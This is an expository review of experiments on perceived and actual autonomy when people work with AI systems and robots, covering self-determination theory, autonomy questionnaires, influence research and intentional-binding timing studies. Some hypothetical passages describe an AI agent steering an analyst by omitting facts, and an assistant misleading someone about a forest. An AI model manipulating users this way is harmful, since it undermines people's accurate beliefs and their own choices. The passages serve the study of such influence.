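# Experimental tests of perceived and actual autonomy between people and artificial agents

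## What it means to keep one's autonomy when working with an artificial agent

Psychologists, roboticists and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) run experiments on autonomy to find out whose goals and reasons determine a choice when a person and an artificial agent work on it together. Here, an artificial agent is an AI system or robot that takes part in a task by advising, choosing or acting, such as a chatbot that recommends a statistical method or a robot arm that carries one end of a plank. In some experiments, researchers ask people how free they felt. In others, they change what the agent recommends, or how much of a movement it controls, and check whether the result changes. Most of the work concerns the human partner, but a smaller set of experiments examines cases in which an AI system goes along with a person's wishes against its own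 assessment.

Measures of perceived and actual autonomy can produce different results for the same person. Someone may feel entirely free while the agent steers their choice, or feel pressured but still decide for their own reasons. To interpret such results, readers need to know what autonomy is and which closely related concepts an experiment may have measured instead.

### Autonomy and its close relatives

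People act autonomously when they act on goals, values and reasons that they accept as their own. In psychology, this idea comes from self-determination theory, an account of human motivation. In *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2022) distinguish acting with a sense of volition and endorsement from acting under pressure, whether internal or external.

Suppose a nurse follows the shift plan that a scheduling program proposes. She may do so because her bonus depends on it, which Ryan and Deci call external regulation, or because she would feel guilty about making trouble, which they call introjected regulation. She may instead believe that an even spread of night shifts matters (identified regulation), and that belief may also fit with her other values (integrated regulation). Her behaviour is the same in all four cases, but her autonomy increases from each to the next. An experimenter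 could not remove the pressure on the guilty nurse by sending her supervisor out of the room, because that pressure comes from the nurse herself.

None of this requires her to plan the shifts alone. Ryan and Deci separate autonomy from independence and allow that people can depend on a partner willingly. She also doesn't need to have invented her own values. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, nobody creates values from nothing, and autonomy need only require the capacity to assess them critically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a stricter view, on which a person living under another's command lacks autonomy even if she entered the arrangement freely. Critics reply that the word then fits only the ways of life that the theorist approves of. The stricter view also assumes too much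 about work with artificial agents, since by definition anyone who routinely left one kind of decision to a better-informed system would have lost autonomy.

Agency requires less than autonomy. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, describe it as the capacity to act intentionally and to produce actions that are one's own. The sense of agency is the feeling or judgement of having caused an action and its outcome. A clerk who stamps a form under threat has both agency and the sense of agency, because he means to stamp it and knows that he did, but he has no reason for stamping it that he accepts as his own. Control is the degree to which a person's input determines what happens, and someone can have a great deal of it while using it to carry out another person's wishes. Agreement is only a match between two answers, however that match came about.

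Researchers have not always distinguished autonomy from the sense of agency. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies of people with robots and found two research traditions with little overlap. One measures autonomy with questionnaires built on self-determination theory, and the other measures the sense of agency, mainly through judgements of timing. They note that it is still unclear whether people must feel that they caused an action before they can feel that it expresses their values. Until this is known, findings about agency can't be treated as findings about autonomy.

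The wider field uses these terms even more loosely. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction from 1990 to 2022 and found that only 58 explicitly defined agency or autonomy. They then sorted what the papers seemed to mean under four aspects, and a paper could count under more than one.

| Aspect | What the papers looked at, with the number of papers |
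|---|---|
| Self-causality and identity | Carrying out a task (122); making decisions (99); whether the outcome fits the person's values and goals (41); how technology shapes those values and goals (24) |
| Experience and material expression | What people can really do or bring about (113); what it feels like to them (79) |
| Time-scale | A few seconds or less (13); up to a few hours (113); days or longer (77) |
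| Independence and interdependence | Acting without others (50); relying on others or acting with them (54) |

Three times as many papers dealt with carrying out a task as with whether the outcome fitted the person's values, although the fit with values is much closer to what self-determination theory means by autonomy. Time-scale also complicates measurement. Bennett and colleagues found three papers that reported apparent paradoxes, in which a restriction seemed to increase autonomy. For example, people blocked their own access to distracting websites, giving up some freedom for the afternoon to pursue goals they held for much longer. A half-hour experiment could easily score this as a loss of autonomy.

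### Felt and actual autonomy

Perceived autonomy is how self-directed people feel during or after a task, as measured by what they say or do. Actual autonomy is how far a choice depends on the chooser's own goals and reasons. Assessing it means considering what would have happened under other conditions.

There is good evidence that people's sense of control can differ from their actual control, at least for simple actions. Bennett and colleagues describe two papers in which a device electrically stimulated people's muscles, making them respond to an event before they would have moved by themselves. When the experimenters delayed the pulse slightly, people felt more strongly that they had acted, though the device still moved them before they would have moved by themselves. In the other direction, Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo report that people's sense of agency tends to fall when they see an AI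 system as more of an agent, even if their objective control stays the same. These results are about causing things, and a considered choice is more complicated, but an invented case shows how the same difference could arise there.

Ines, an analyst, works for a city that wants to know whether a training course raised wages. She can compare average wages or median wages, the median being the wage of the middle earner. The average shows a clear gain, mostly because a few trainees found very well-paid jobs, but the median hardly moves. Either method is defensible, but Ines and the city care most about the typical trainee, which is a reason to use the median. She works with an artificial agent that favours the average.

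Researchers often make choices like hers. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) starts from a study in which 42 human teams analysed one dataset on immigration. AI agents working on the same data reproduced 72% of the ideological gap between the human teams' estimates. 78% of the agents' reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts, so methods that reviewers accept can lead to opposite conclusions.

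Now suppose the agent explains both methods fairly and adds that it would use the average. Ines picks the median because of the city's question. She feels free and she is, since she would have picked the median for the same reason whichever method the agent favoured. In another version, the agent asks for her view at every step and thanks her for it, but never mentions the few high earners. Ines picks the average and feels just as free. But if the agent had favoured the median and been equally selective in presenting it, she would have picked the median just as happily, so her perceived autonomy is high while her actual autonomy is low.

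Ines can also feel less autonomous than she is. Suppose the agent objects three times to her using the median, and her employer makes her justify in writing every departure from its advice. She feels pushed around and would say so on a questionnaire, yet she still files the median for her original reason. If only a supervisor could overrule the agent, and the supervisor was away until after the deadline, she would file the average against her own judgement, and her feeling of being pushed would be accurate.

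The "what would have happened" test needs some care, because a person's choice can depend on what the agent told her without any loss of autonomy. If the agent had pointed out a real flaw in the wage records that made the median unreliable, and Ines had changed her mind, she would have been following a reason that she accepts. The worrying case is one in which her choice changes with the agent's preference while the good reasons on each side stay the same.

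### Five ways to end up agreeing

An experimenter usually sees much less than this. The record may show only that the agent recommended the average and that Ines reported the average. At least five histories fit it:

1. She had already settled on the average, and the advice changed nothing.
2. The agent gave her good reasons, and they convinced her.
3. She chose to defer. Deference means letting another's judgement settle a question. It may be a considered choice, because the agent has a good record on such problems and she has other work to do. It can also harden into a habit that she never examines.
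4. She yielded to pressure, from her employer or the agent's insistence or her own fear of looking ignorant, and still thinks the median better.
5. The agent steered her without her noticing, by leaving out a fact or by the order in which it described the options.

Prior agreement, honest persuasion and considered deference all leave her autonomy intact, although when she defers, her own reasons determine her decision to rely on the agent rather than her choice of method. One sign of considered deference would be that she stops relying on the agent once it begins to make mistakes. We should worry about pressure and unnoticed steering, and real cases will often mix several of these five histories.

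Even if Ines answers candidly, she can report only the pressure she noticed, not steering that she missed. A general form of this problem faces an influential family of philosophical theories, which hold that a desire is one's own if one endorses it on reflection. According to an objection set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation may distort the reflection as much as the desire, and checking that reflection with more reflection starts a regress. Some theorists therefore ask how the person came to have the desire. Experimenters are better placed than most to answer that, because they can arrange the process themselves.

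The social psychologist Herbert Kelman began to distinguish some of these histories in the 1950s. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recalls an early study in which schoolchildren heard a message about comic books that went against their own opinions and then wrote essays on the subject. Some had strong instructions and a sure reward for taking the speaker's side, while others had much more freedom. The children under pressure conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires given before and after showed that the freer children changed their opinions more.

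From such results Kelman distinguished compliance from internalisation. Compliance means going along with another's wish or suggestion without accepting the reasons for it. In Kelman's version, people comply to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. Internalisation means adopting a view and keeping it after the source and its pressure are gone, which on Kelman's account people do because the view fits their own values. Identification lies between the two, and means accepting influence to keep up a relationship that matters to who one is.

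Kelman used this distinction to predict when each kind of change would show. To test the prediction, he played Black college freshmen one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards and punishments, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would in effect oversee, one with the speaker only in mind, and one with neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of attitude only when the speaker would oversee their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed a change only when they had the speaker in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed one regardless.

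Checking whether a view lasts after its source is removed is a real test, but it detects compliance better than other kinds of influence. A view that lasts is probably not mere compliance, but it may still be the product of steering. In Kelman's account, people internalise views from sources they find credible, and a credible source can be wrong or selective. If Ines never learns about the high earners, she may still use the average next month without the agent, and her view will look thoroughly internalised. Ryan and Deci's introjected motives could also pass the test, since people can feel guilty without an audience.

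### When influence becomes a loss

An agent can change people's minds and still be safe. Colleagues and textbooks influence people all the time, and an adviser whose advice never made a difference would be useless. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, describes AI's influence in personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases and sees the risk in steering that distorts rather than informs. That distinction is roughly right, though much influence is hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics for someone who has failed to persuade by reasons and will not use force, including charm, guilt, exaggerating an option's advantages, and creating a mood that makes it seem more fitting than it is. A conversational agent can produce text with any of these effects.

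*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives one account of what harmful influence does, designed to be applied to 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their values. An interaction is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions.

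They give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might leave her factual beliefs accurate but pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Or she might know the facts and value the forest but, short of time, let the assistant draft a public comment that doesn't say what she thinks.

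The definition is deliberately narrow. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference, changed behaviour, or the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS, as disempowering in themselves. The definition also distinguishes sensibly between Ines's cases. When the agent hides the high earners, she holds a false belief about what the average describes, and her report no longer serves what she values. When the employer's rule forces her to use the average, her beliefs and judgement are sound, and only her action conflicts with her values. When she has to write justifications but still files the median, she meets none of the definition's conditions, even if the extra work is unpleasant.

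This definition is weak because it considers only outcomes. If an agent flattered someone into a true belief about the forest, and the belief led her to act on her own values, she would not count as disempowered. That is too lenient if autonomy depends on how a person comes to hold a view. The definition also relies heavily on the word "inauthentic", yet people sometimes change their values for good reasons during a conversation. It helps that Sharma and colleagues define values as the deeper principles that guide a person across situations, but chat transcripts often do not reveal those principles. They therefore mostly rated the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. Experimenters have an advantage here because they can ask people what they care about before the agent says anything.

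## Questionnaires that ask people how autonomous they felt

After the task, most experimenters ask people how free they felt. Participants usually rate a list of statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researchers average the ratings into a single score. This score is good evidence of perceived autonomy, since nobody knows better than the participants how free they felt, but it is much weaker evidence about whose reasons determined their choices.

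### The main instruments

Self-determination theory treats autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs, alongside competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Need-satisfaction scales measure how well an activity meets each need. *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) used six autonomy items of this kind to compare two versions of a travel-booking chatbot. People rated statements such as "I felt like I could decide how to complete the tasks" from 1 to 5. Five of the six items concern freedom in how to do the task. Only one, "I felt like I could pretty much be myself when completing the tasks", comes close to measuring whether people acted on their own values.

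Researchers often adapt an older scale by changing a few words. To compare human and AI tutors, *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) took six items from the Learning Climate Questionnaire and replaced "instructor" with "tutor". That questionnaire measures autonomy support, or how much the teacher seems to respect the student's choices. A student could rate the tutor highly on this and still feel that the exam leaves her no choice. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote five items, such as "The system helped the user make their own decisions", for people who watched someone else use an application. *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of planning tasks for robots, used matching items in the first person.

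The Intrinsic Motivation Inventory comes from the same theory and has a set of items on perceived choice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) adapted four of them for people who recommended exercises with an AI system's help. One is "I recommended exercises in the way I wanted to". Another is about feeling "strongly influenced by the AI", and agreeing with it lowers the score. That item is a questionable measure of autonomy, because someone whom the AI had convinced with good reasons would agree with it and score lower, although honest persuasion leaves autonomy intact.

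*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal and colleagues, 2017) introduced a questionnaire that measures whether people feel in control of their actions, which is more basic than autonomy. Its 13 items, rated on a seven-point scale, include positive statements ("I am in full control of what I do") and negative ones ("My actions just happen without my intention"). The items concern people's general beliefs about themselves, and the scores are fairly stable. When 91 people answered again after two months, their scores on the two parts correlated at 0.78 and 0.74 with their first scores. That stability makes the scale less suited to measuring the effect of a half-hour session with a robot. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, instead used six items inspired by the scale. Even a well-adapted version would measure agency rather than autonomy, so a clerk who stamps a form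 under threat could score highly on it.

Other scales measure psychological reactance, which is resistance to a felt threat to one's freedom and often includes anger and an urge to do the opposite. Sankaran and colleagues measured it with five items, among them "Advice and recommendations might induce the user to do just the opposite". Across eight applications, the correlation between reactance and perceived autonomy ranged from -0.40 to -0.53, so the two are related but distinct, and a person can notice that an application restricts her without minding.

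Reactance measures can detect large effects. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared styles of chatbot feedback. The Verbal Leakage style, in which the chatbot seems to let slip what it wants the person to do, scored 2.83 for perceived threat to freedom, and a polite style scored 2.00. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.90. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. But a low threat score doesn't rule out steering, because a polite agent can leave out a fact as easily as a rude one.

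Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, developed separate scales for two losses that earlier work had treated as one. In their surveys, perceived loss of autonomy mattered when technology took over shopping, a personally meaningful task, while perceived loss of personal control had more influence in driving. This fits the difference between autonomy and control, since a passenger in a self-driving car gives up steering but still goes where she wants, whereas a shopping agent that picks her clothes takes over a choice that expresses her taste.

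### Few studies and few shared measures

Researchers who work with robots have rarely used the same instrument twice. Glawe and colleagues began their review with 728 records from five databases, or 530 without duplicates. Two reviewers read the 201 articles left after a first screening and agreed on the final 22, ten of which appeared in 2023. No study combined the two research traditions. Five used intentional binding, the tendency to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. Only one of these five added a questionnaire, and it also asked about agency.

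Only two of the articles used the same questionnaire. Some items were also ambiguous. For example, a hotel guest who agrees that a service robot "gives me various options and choices" may mean the buttons on its screen or the tasks it can do for her, and a robot with more buttons doesn't necessarily do more tasks.

The results were mixed. Hospitality workers in China whose jobs involved service robots reported more autonomy than others. Children who tutored a robot reported less than children who tutored another child, but that study defined autonomy as managing the tutor's role without outside help, which is closer to independence. An online learning companion designed to support people's psychological needs made no difference. Glawe and colleagues did not pool the results, because the studies differed too much, and they did not grade the studies for quality. Their search also missed two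 relevant studies, which colleagues pointed out to them. Their review is a good guide to what researchers have measured, but it doesn't show whether robots raise or lower perceived autonomy.

### How far the scores move in experiments

Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox*, tested whether explanations help people feel that a decision is theirs. They gave 557 undergraduates, mostly business students, ten workplace scenarios, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, each with an AI recommendation. One group saw six to eight bullet points of reasons and the other saw a brief statement. After each scenario, the students rated seven items on a five-point scale, including "I would feel this decision is MY decision". The group with detailed explanations averaged 3.73 and the other group averaged 3.84 (d = -0.19).

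That is a very small difference. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one given the brief recommendation would have the higher score about 55% of the time, against 50% if explanations had no effect. Margondai and colleagues call the result robust, which is hard to accept. They describe ten scenarios but report a pattern across "six tested scenarios", and only two of these gave statistically significant results (p = 0.016 and 0.030). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. When the students rated their autonomy with AI at the end of the session, the groups averaged 3.38 and 3.37.

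Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because perceived autonomy could fall while actual autonomy rose. A student who has read eight good reasons for hiring a candidate has less left to work out, so she may feel that the decision is less her own. But she is also better able to judge the recommendation than a student who has seen only its conclusion.

The travel-booking experiment tested a more obvious form of control. One version of the chatbot filed a business-trip request as soon as it had enough information, and the other asked the person to confirm first. The analysis covers 462 participants, although the abstract gives 451. Hennekeuser and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived autonomy between the two versions (p = 1.000 after correction for multiple tests). When they analysed autonomy together with trust, transparency, ease of use and usefulness, the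 difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). A model that also included age and gender explained 3.5% of the variation in those ratings.

This experiment does not rule out that people care whether software asks before it acts. Every participant played Anna Schneider, an employee who had to travel from Hamburg to Munich on a set date. They had no plans of their own for the chatbot to override, and they rated how far they could be themselves while pretending to be her. A confirmation step might matter much more to someone spending their own money.

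Sankaran and colleagues showed 328 participants videos of someone else using eight applications, including a film recommender and a navigation system. Explanations raised the average autonomy rating by less than a tenth of a point, which was not significant, though they did help for navigation. Together with the slight drop that Margondai and colleagues found, this suggests that explanations have little general effect on perceived autonomy, at least among people who imagine or watch a decision that isn't theirs.

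The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is more informative, because the 628 participants made real choices and the researchers knew when the AI was wrong. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. Some saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's recommendation. Others saw a contrastive explanation of why the AI's exercise was better than one that a person might well have chosen. Another group chose first and then read why the AI's exercise was better than their own.

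People who saw a contrastive explanation before they chose reported more autonomy than those who saw an ordinary one, and about as much as people who had no AI. Those who chose first and then read a critique reported less. Yet all four groups with AI followed its wrong recommendations at similar rates, between 54% and 59%.

The AI was right 71% of the time, while people working alone were right about 30% of the time, so many participants may have had good reasons to follow it. The rate at which they followed wrong advice therefore shows how much the AI's answers influenced theirs, but it doesn't measure lost autonomy. Across individuals, this rate had a correlation of only -0.15 with perceived autonomy, which accounted for about 2% of the variation in how often people followed wrong advice. Perceived autonomy had the same weak negative correlation with accuracy. People who departed from the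 AI's advice apparently felt slightly more autonomous whether or not they were right, so the scale may partly have measured independence from the AI.

### Whether the work feels like one's own

Some researchers ask people about felt ownership, the sense that a piece of work is their own, which can differ from the sense of having made the decisions. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of professional analysis, people reported similar control over decisions with and without AI, but they felt less ownership of the result in every version that used AI.

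*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. People tended to disown work when they had merely approved what the AI produced. One respondent wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Some disowned code they could not understand and did not feel responsible for fixing. People kept a sense of ownership when they had led the work, gone through several rounds with the AI or rewritten its output. A few said even bad output had contributed to their sense of ownership, because rejecting it had taught them what they wanted.

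People could own a task without being able to do it alone. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. The tasks people owned included illustrations for books by writers who could not draw, while routine emails were typical of the tasks they disowned. These results fit the view that autonomy doesn't require independence. A writer who knows what her pictures should show, and rejects those that don't show it, is pursuing her own goal even though the AI does the drawing.

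Wei and colleagues describe their survey as exploratory. They recruited through their own networks and received 52 complete responses, many from heavy AI users. Respondents also chose the tasks themselves, so an email may have felt foreign because it was a chore rather than because AI wrote it. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) has a larger sample but a similar weakness. In its first study, 201 American adults recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and rated how authentic they had felt each time. The paper concludes that AI use reduces authenticity, but people may turn to AI for work they care less about. Participants who rate both kinds of work in one sitting can also guess what the researchers are comparing.

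Ownership scales also measure more than autonomy. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, drew on the Psychological Ownership Questionnaire, whose original five parts include a sense of belonging at work and belief in one's ability to do the job. An employee could score highly on both parts while carrying out a plan she disagrees with.

### What can go wrong with the answers

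Many studies rely on untested items or on a single item. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviewers, used custom items and measured autonomy as whether participants felt a greater sense of control. With one item, researchers can't check whether an odd answer reflects the experience or the wording. One advantage of single items is that they keep different judgements apart. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) asked people who had written an essay whether they felt in control, were content with the result and would publish it under their own name, and analysed the answers separately.

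Longer scales often combine such things. The seven items that Margondai and colleagues wrote cover control, responsibility, authority and independence, and only one concerns the person's values. The ratings were highly consistent with each other (0.92 on a measure with a maximum of 1), so the items have something in common, but it may not be autonomy. In the travel-booking experiment, ratings of autonomy, trust, transparency, ease of use and usefulness all correlated with one another, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.67. Some of this probably reflects a real connection, since a confusing chatbot does limit what people can do with it, but some may only mean that people who liked the chatbot rated it higher on everything.

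People also pick up on what a researcher hopes to find. The questionnaire in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) includes statements such as "PaCC increased my sense of agency", where PaCC is a tool under study. It also includes negative statements, which helps, but participants still learn which tool and which feeling the researchers care about. A better method is to give separate groups different versions of a tool and ask them all the same neutral questions. A general wish to please should then raise every group's score by about the same amount and leave the difference between groups intact.

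The last problem is that people often don't know what moved them, and rewording the questions won't solve it. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by relying on general ideas about what would be a sensible reason.

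If Ines's agent never mentioned the few high earners, she is in the same position as the shoppers and would sincerely deny that the agent had strongly influenced her. Analysts' written accounts of why they chose a method have the same weakness. So does Wei and colleagues' survey question about what most affected felt ownership, since it asks people what caused a feeling. Their answers are useful as hypotheses, which an experiment could test by assigning some people to approve a draft and others to rewrite it.

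Nisbett and Wilson's argument concerns the causes of behaviour, so it doesn't apply to much of what people report. People can usually say what they wanted, what they noticed and whether they felt pressured. In one of the studies that Glawe and colleagues reviewed, a delivery robot displayed the path it expected an approaching pedestrian to take. Nobody told the pedestrians to follow it, but they felt pressure to comply and their ratings of their own agency fell, which an observer might not have noticed from watching them walk past.

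How free people feel also matters apart from what it reveals about their choices. Research on self-determination theory has repeatedly found that people whose need for autonomy is satisfied report greater well-being. When Ines files the median despite feeling pushed around, a questionnaire would show harm that a record of her choices would miss. Her employer would have good reason to want to know about it before she started looking for another job.

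## Timing experiments on the feeling of having caused an outcome

Some researchers use intentional binding to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. In a typical experiment, a person presses a key, hears a tone and judges the time between them. Many researchers treat judging the gap to be shorter than it was as a sign that the person feels they caused the tone. The method is attractive partly because people estimating a fraction of a second probably don't know which answer would make them look in control.

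### How the measurement works

In the Libet clock method, named after the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, a person watches a pointer move round a dial and then reports where it was when she pressed a key or heard a tone. If the pointer goes round every three seconds and the dial has 60 marks, each mark stands for 50 milliseconds (ms). If she pressed at mark 30 and reports mark 31, her error is +50 ms. The experimenter averages many such errors and compares them with her errors on trials where she pressed the key and no tone followed, or heard a tone without pressing anything. Suppose that, compared with those trials, she reports her key press 15 ms later when it produces a tone, and reports the tone 45 ms earlier when her key press produced it. She then experiences the two events as 60 ms closer together.

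In interval estimation, the person estimates the gap between her key press and its outcome without using a clock. If she judges a 500 ms gap to be 440 ms, her error is 440 - 500 = -60 ms. She may underestimate every short gap, so the experimenter compares this error with a baseline, such as her error for the gap between two tones that she merely hears. If she judges a 500 ms gap between tones to be 480 ms, her baseline error is -20 ms, and the key press has shortened the perceived gap by a further 40 ms. But if she judges it to be 430 ms, her baseline error is -70 ms, and there is no binding.

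Both methods are open to bias. People tend to remember a moving pointer as further along than it was, and a key press often lasts more than 200 ms, so people can differ on which part they count as the moment of pressing. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) discusses these and other distortions of the clock. The two methods may also measure different things. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a 2022 comparison in which people's binding scores on the clock did not correlate with their scores on interval estimation.

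Binding also shows up more reliably in group averages than in individuals. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, covers two datasets in which the averages showed the usual effect. But 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in the other had shifts in the opposite direction for the key press or the outcome, so a researcher can't use a binding score to tell whether a particular pilot felt in control.

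### Handing a task to an autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested whether binding weakens as a machine takes over more of a task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight at four levels of automation. Whenever another aircraft appeared on their path, they or the autopilot chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message reported whether this had resolved the conflict, and the participants estimated the delay.

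| Level | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full automation | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

Participants completed nine trials at each level and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each additional step that the autopilot took over, they judged the delay to be longer and felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre.

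At the first three levels, the delay began with the same button press, so any difference between them must come from what happened before the press. People who had chosen the heading themselves apparently experienced the following second or two as shorter. Full automation is harder to compare with these levels because there was no button press, so participants timed the delay from a green light and a sound instead.

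Berberian and colleagues also report that longer estimates went with lower ratings, with an average within-person correlation of -0.84. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because each person contributed only four pairs of numbers, one for each level of automation. Any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four levels, so ratings of boredom might have correlated with the estimates just as strongly.

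Workload may explain part of the timing result. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, discuss an account of time perception in which people register less time when a task takes up their attention. Participants with full control had just been busy choosing and entering a heading. Automation made no significant difference at the 750 ms delay, which is odd because most earlier binding experiments used even shorter gaps. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding depends on the delays people expect from a particular machine.

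*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) lists several later studies in which automation lowered the sense of agency and a few in which it raised it, including one where a computer helped players in a difficult game by ignoring only their mistakes.

### Human and machine partners

The autopilot experiment compared higher and lower levels of automation, so it doesn't show whether people feel less agency because their partner is a machine or because a partner of any kind does part of the work.

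In 2011, the psychologists Sukhvinder Obhi and P. Hall compared human and computer partners. The participant and a partner hidden behind a screen could each press a key to produce a tone, and the participant then learned who had caused it. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) report in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* that participants showed binding with a human partner whether or not they had caused the tone. With a computer partner they showed none, even when they knew that their own key press had produced the tone.

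Obhi and Hall took the result with human partners as evidence of a shared "we" identity. The result with the computer is more puzzling, because these participants said they had caused the tone when they learned that they had. Either a computer partner suppresses the feeling of having caused the tone that normally accompanies such a key press, or binding does not measure that feeling well.

A newer experiment, reported in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), favours the second explanation. In it, 46 students used motorised arms to steer a cursor to one of two virtual buttons, alone, with another student or with a computer that picked a button at random and pulled their hand towards it. On a scale from -3 to +3, they rated their agency at 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and -2.24 with the computer. But their estimates of the gap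 between button and tone, which averaged 500 ms, did not differ significantly. On average, the 41 students in the timing analysis estimated it at about 495 ms alone, 518 ms with another student and 488 ms with the computer.

The students knew that the computer had taken over almost all of the movement, yet their time estimates barely changed. When two students worked together, however, those who reported more agency showed stronger binding. Woolford and Suzuki think this reflects how well each student could predict the shared movement, because the students who led it also showed stronger binding.

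The best evidence on the broader question of whether a machine partner changes felt agency comes from a meta-analysis. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pools the results of studies that compared human partners with artificial ones that performed equally well. Nine studies, with 14 results between them, measured people's sense of controlling their own actions and outside events. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval -0.14 to 0.16). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about twelve times as likely if the kind of partner made no difference as if it did.

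So people seem to feel about as much in control with a machine as with an equally capable human, although nine studies are too few to rule out a small difference. This is compatible with the autopilot results, because a human co-pilot who chose every heading might have reduced participants' sense of agency just as much. Zhou and colleagues also found that people attributed much less agency to artificial partners than to human ones (by 0.71 standard deviations), but on average did not credit themselves with more agency in return.

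### Commands that a computer carries out

People often work with a computer by giving it a command and letting it act. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied this case in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* and separated two levels of the sense of agency. The feeling of agency is the background experience of control that accompanies a voluntary action, usually without our noticing it. The judgement of agency is the conclusion we reach afterwards about who or what caused an outcome. Didion and colleagues measured the feeling with binding and the judgement with ratings.

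Their first study adapted an experiment on pairs of people from Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), *Action and perception in social contexts*. In that experiment, a leader's key press prompted a follower to press another key. The leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the effect of the follower's key press.

Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer and ran the study online. Participants pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the trials, participants pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. In the other half, they pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. After each trial, they estimated one of the three time gaps.

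The analysis covered 35 people. They showed binding between the key press and the beep, judging the gap as shorter than it was. They showed no significant effect between the beep and the voice, and they judged the gap between the voice and the movement as longer than it was. Choosing the direction made no difference to these results.

The second study gave the movement a purpose, with participants steering a small ghost left or right to collect points. The voice now responded directly to their key press, without a beep. Didion and colleagues recruited 50 people and analysed data from 47. They report an average error of -41.9 ms for the gap between the key press and the voice, which they interpret as binding. For the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement, the average error was +30.6 ms, in the opposite direction to binding but not significantly different from zero (p = 0.059). Choosing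 the direction again had no significant effect on the timing.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the ghost to move. They mostly judged that they had caused it when they had chosen the direction and won points. When the computer had chosen, they mostly judged that they had not, whether they won or lost. Didion and colleagues conclude that people can judge themselves responsible for an outcome without having had an immediate feeling of agency over it.

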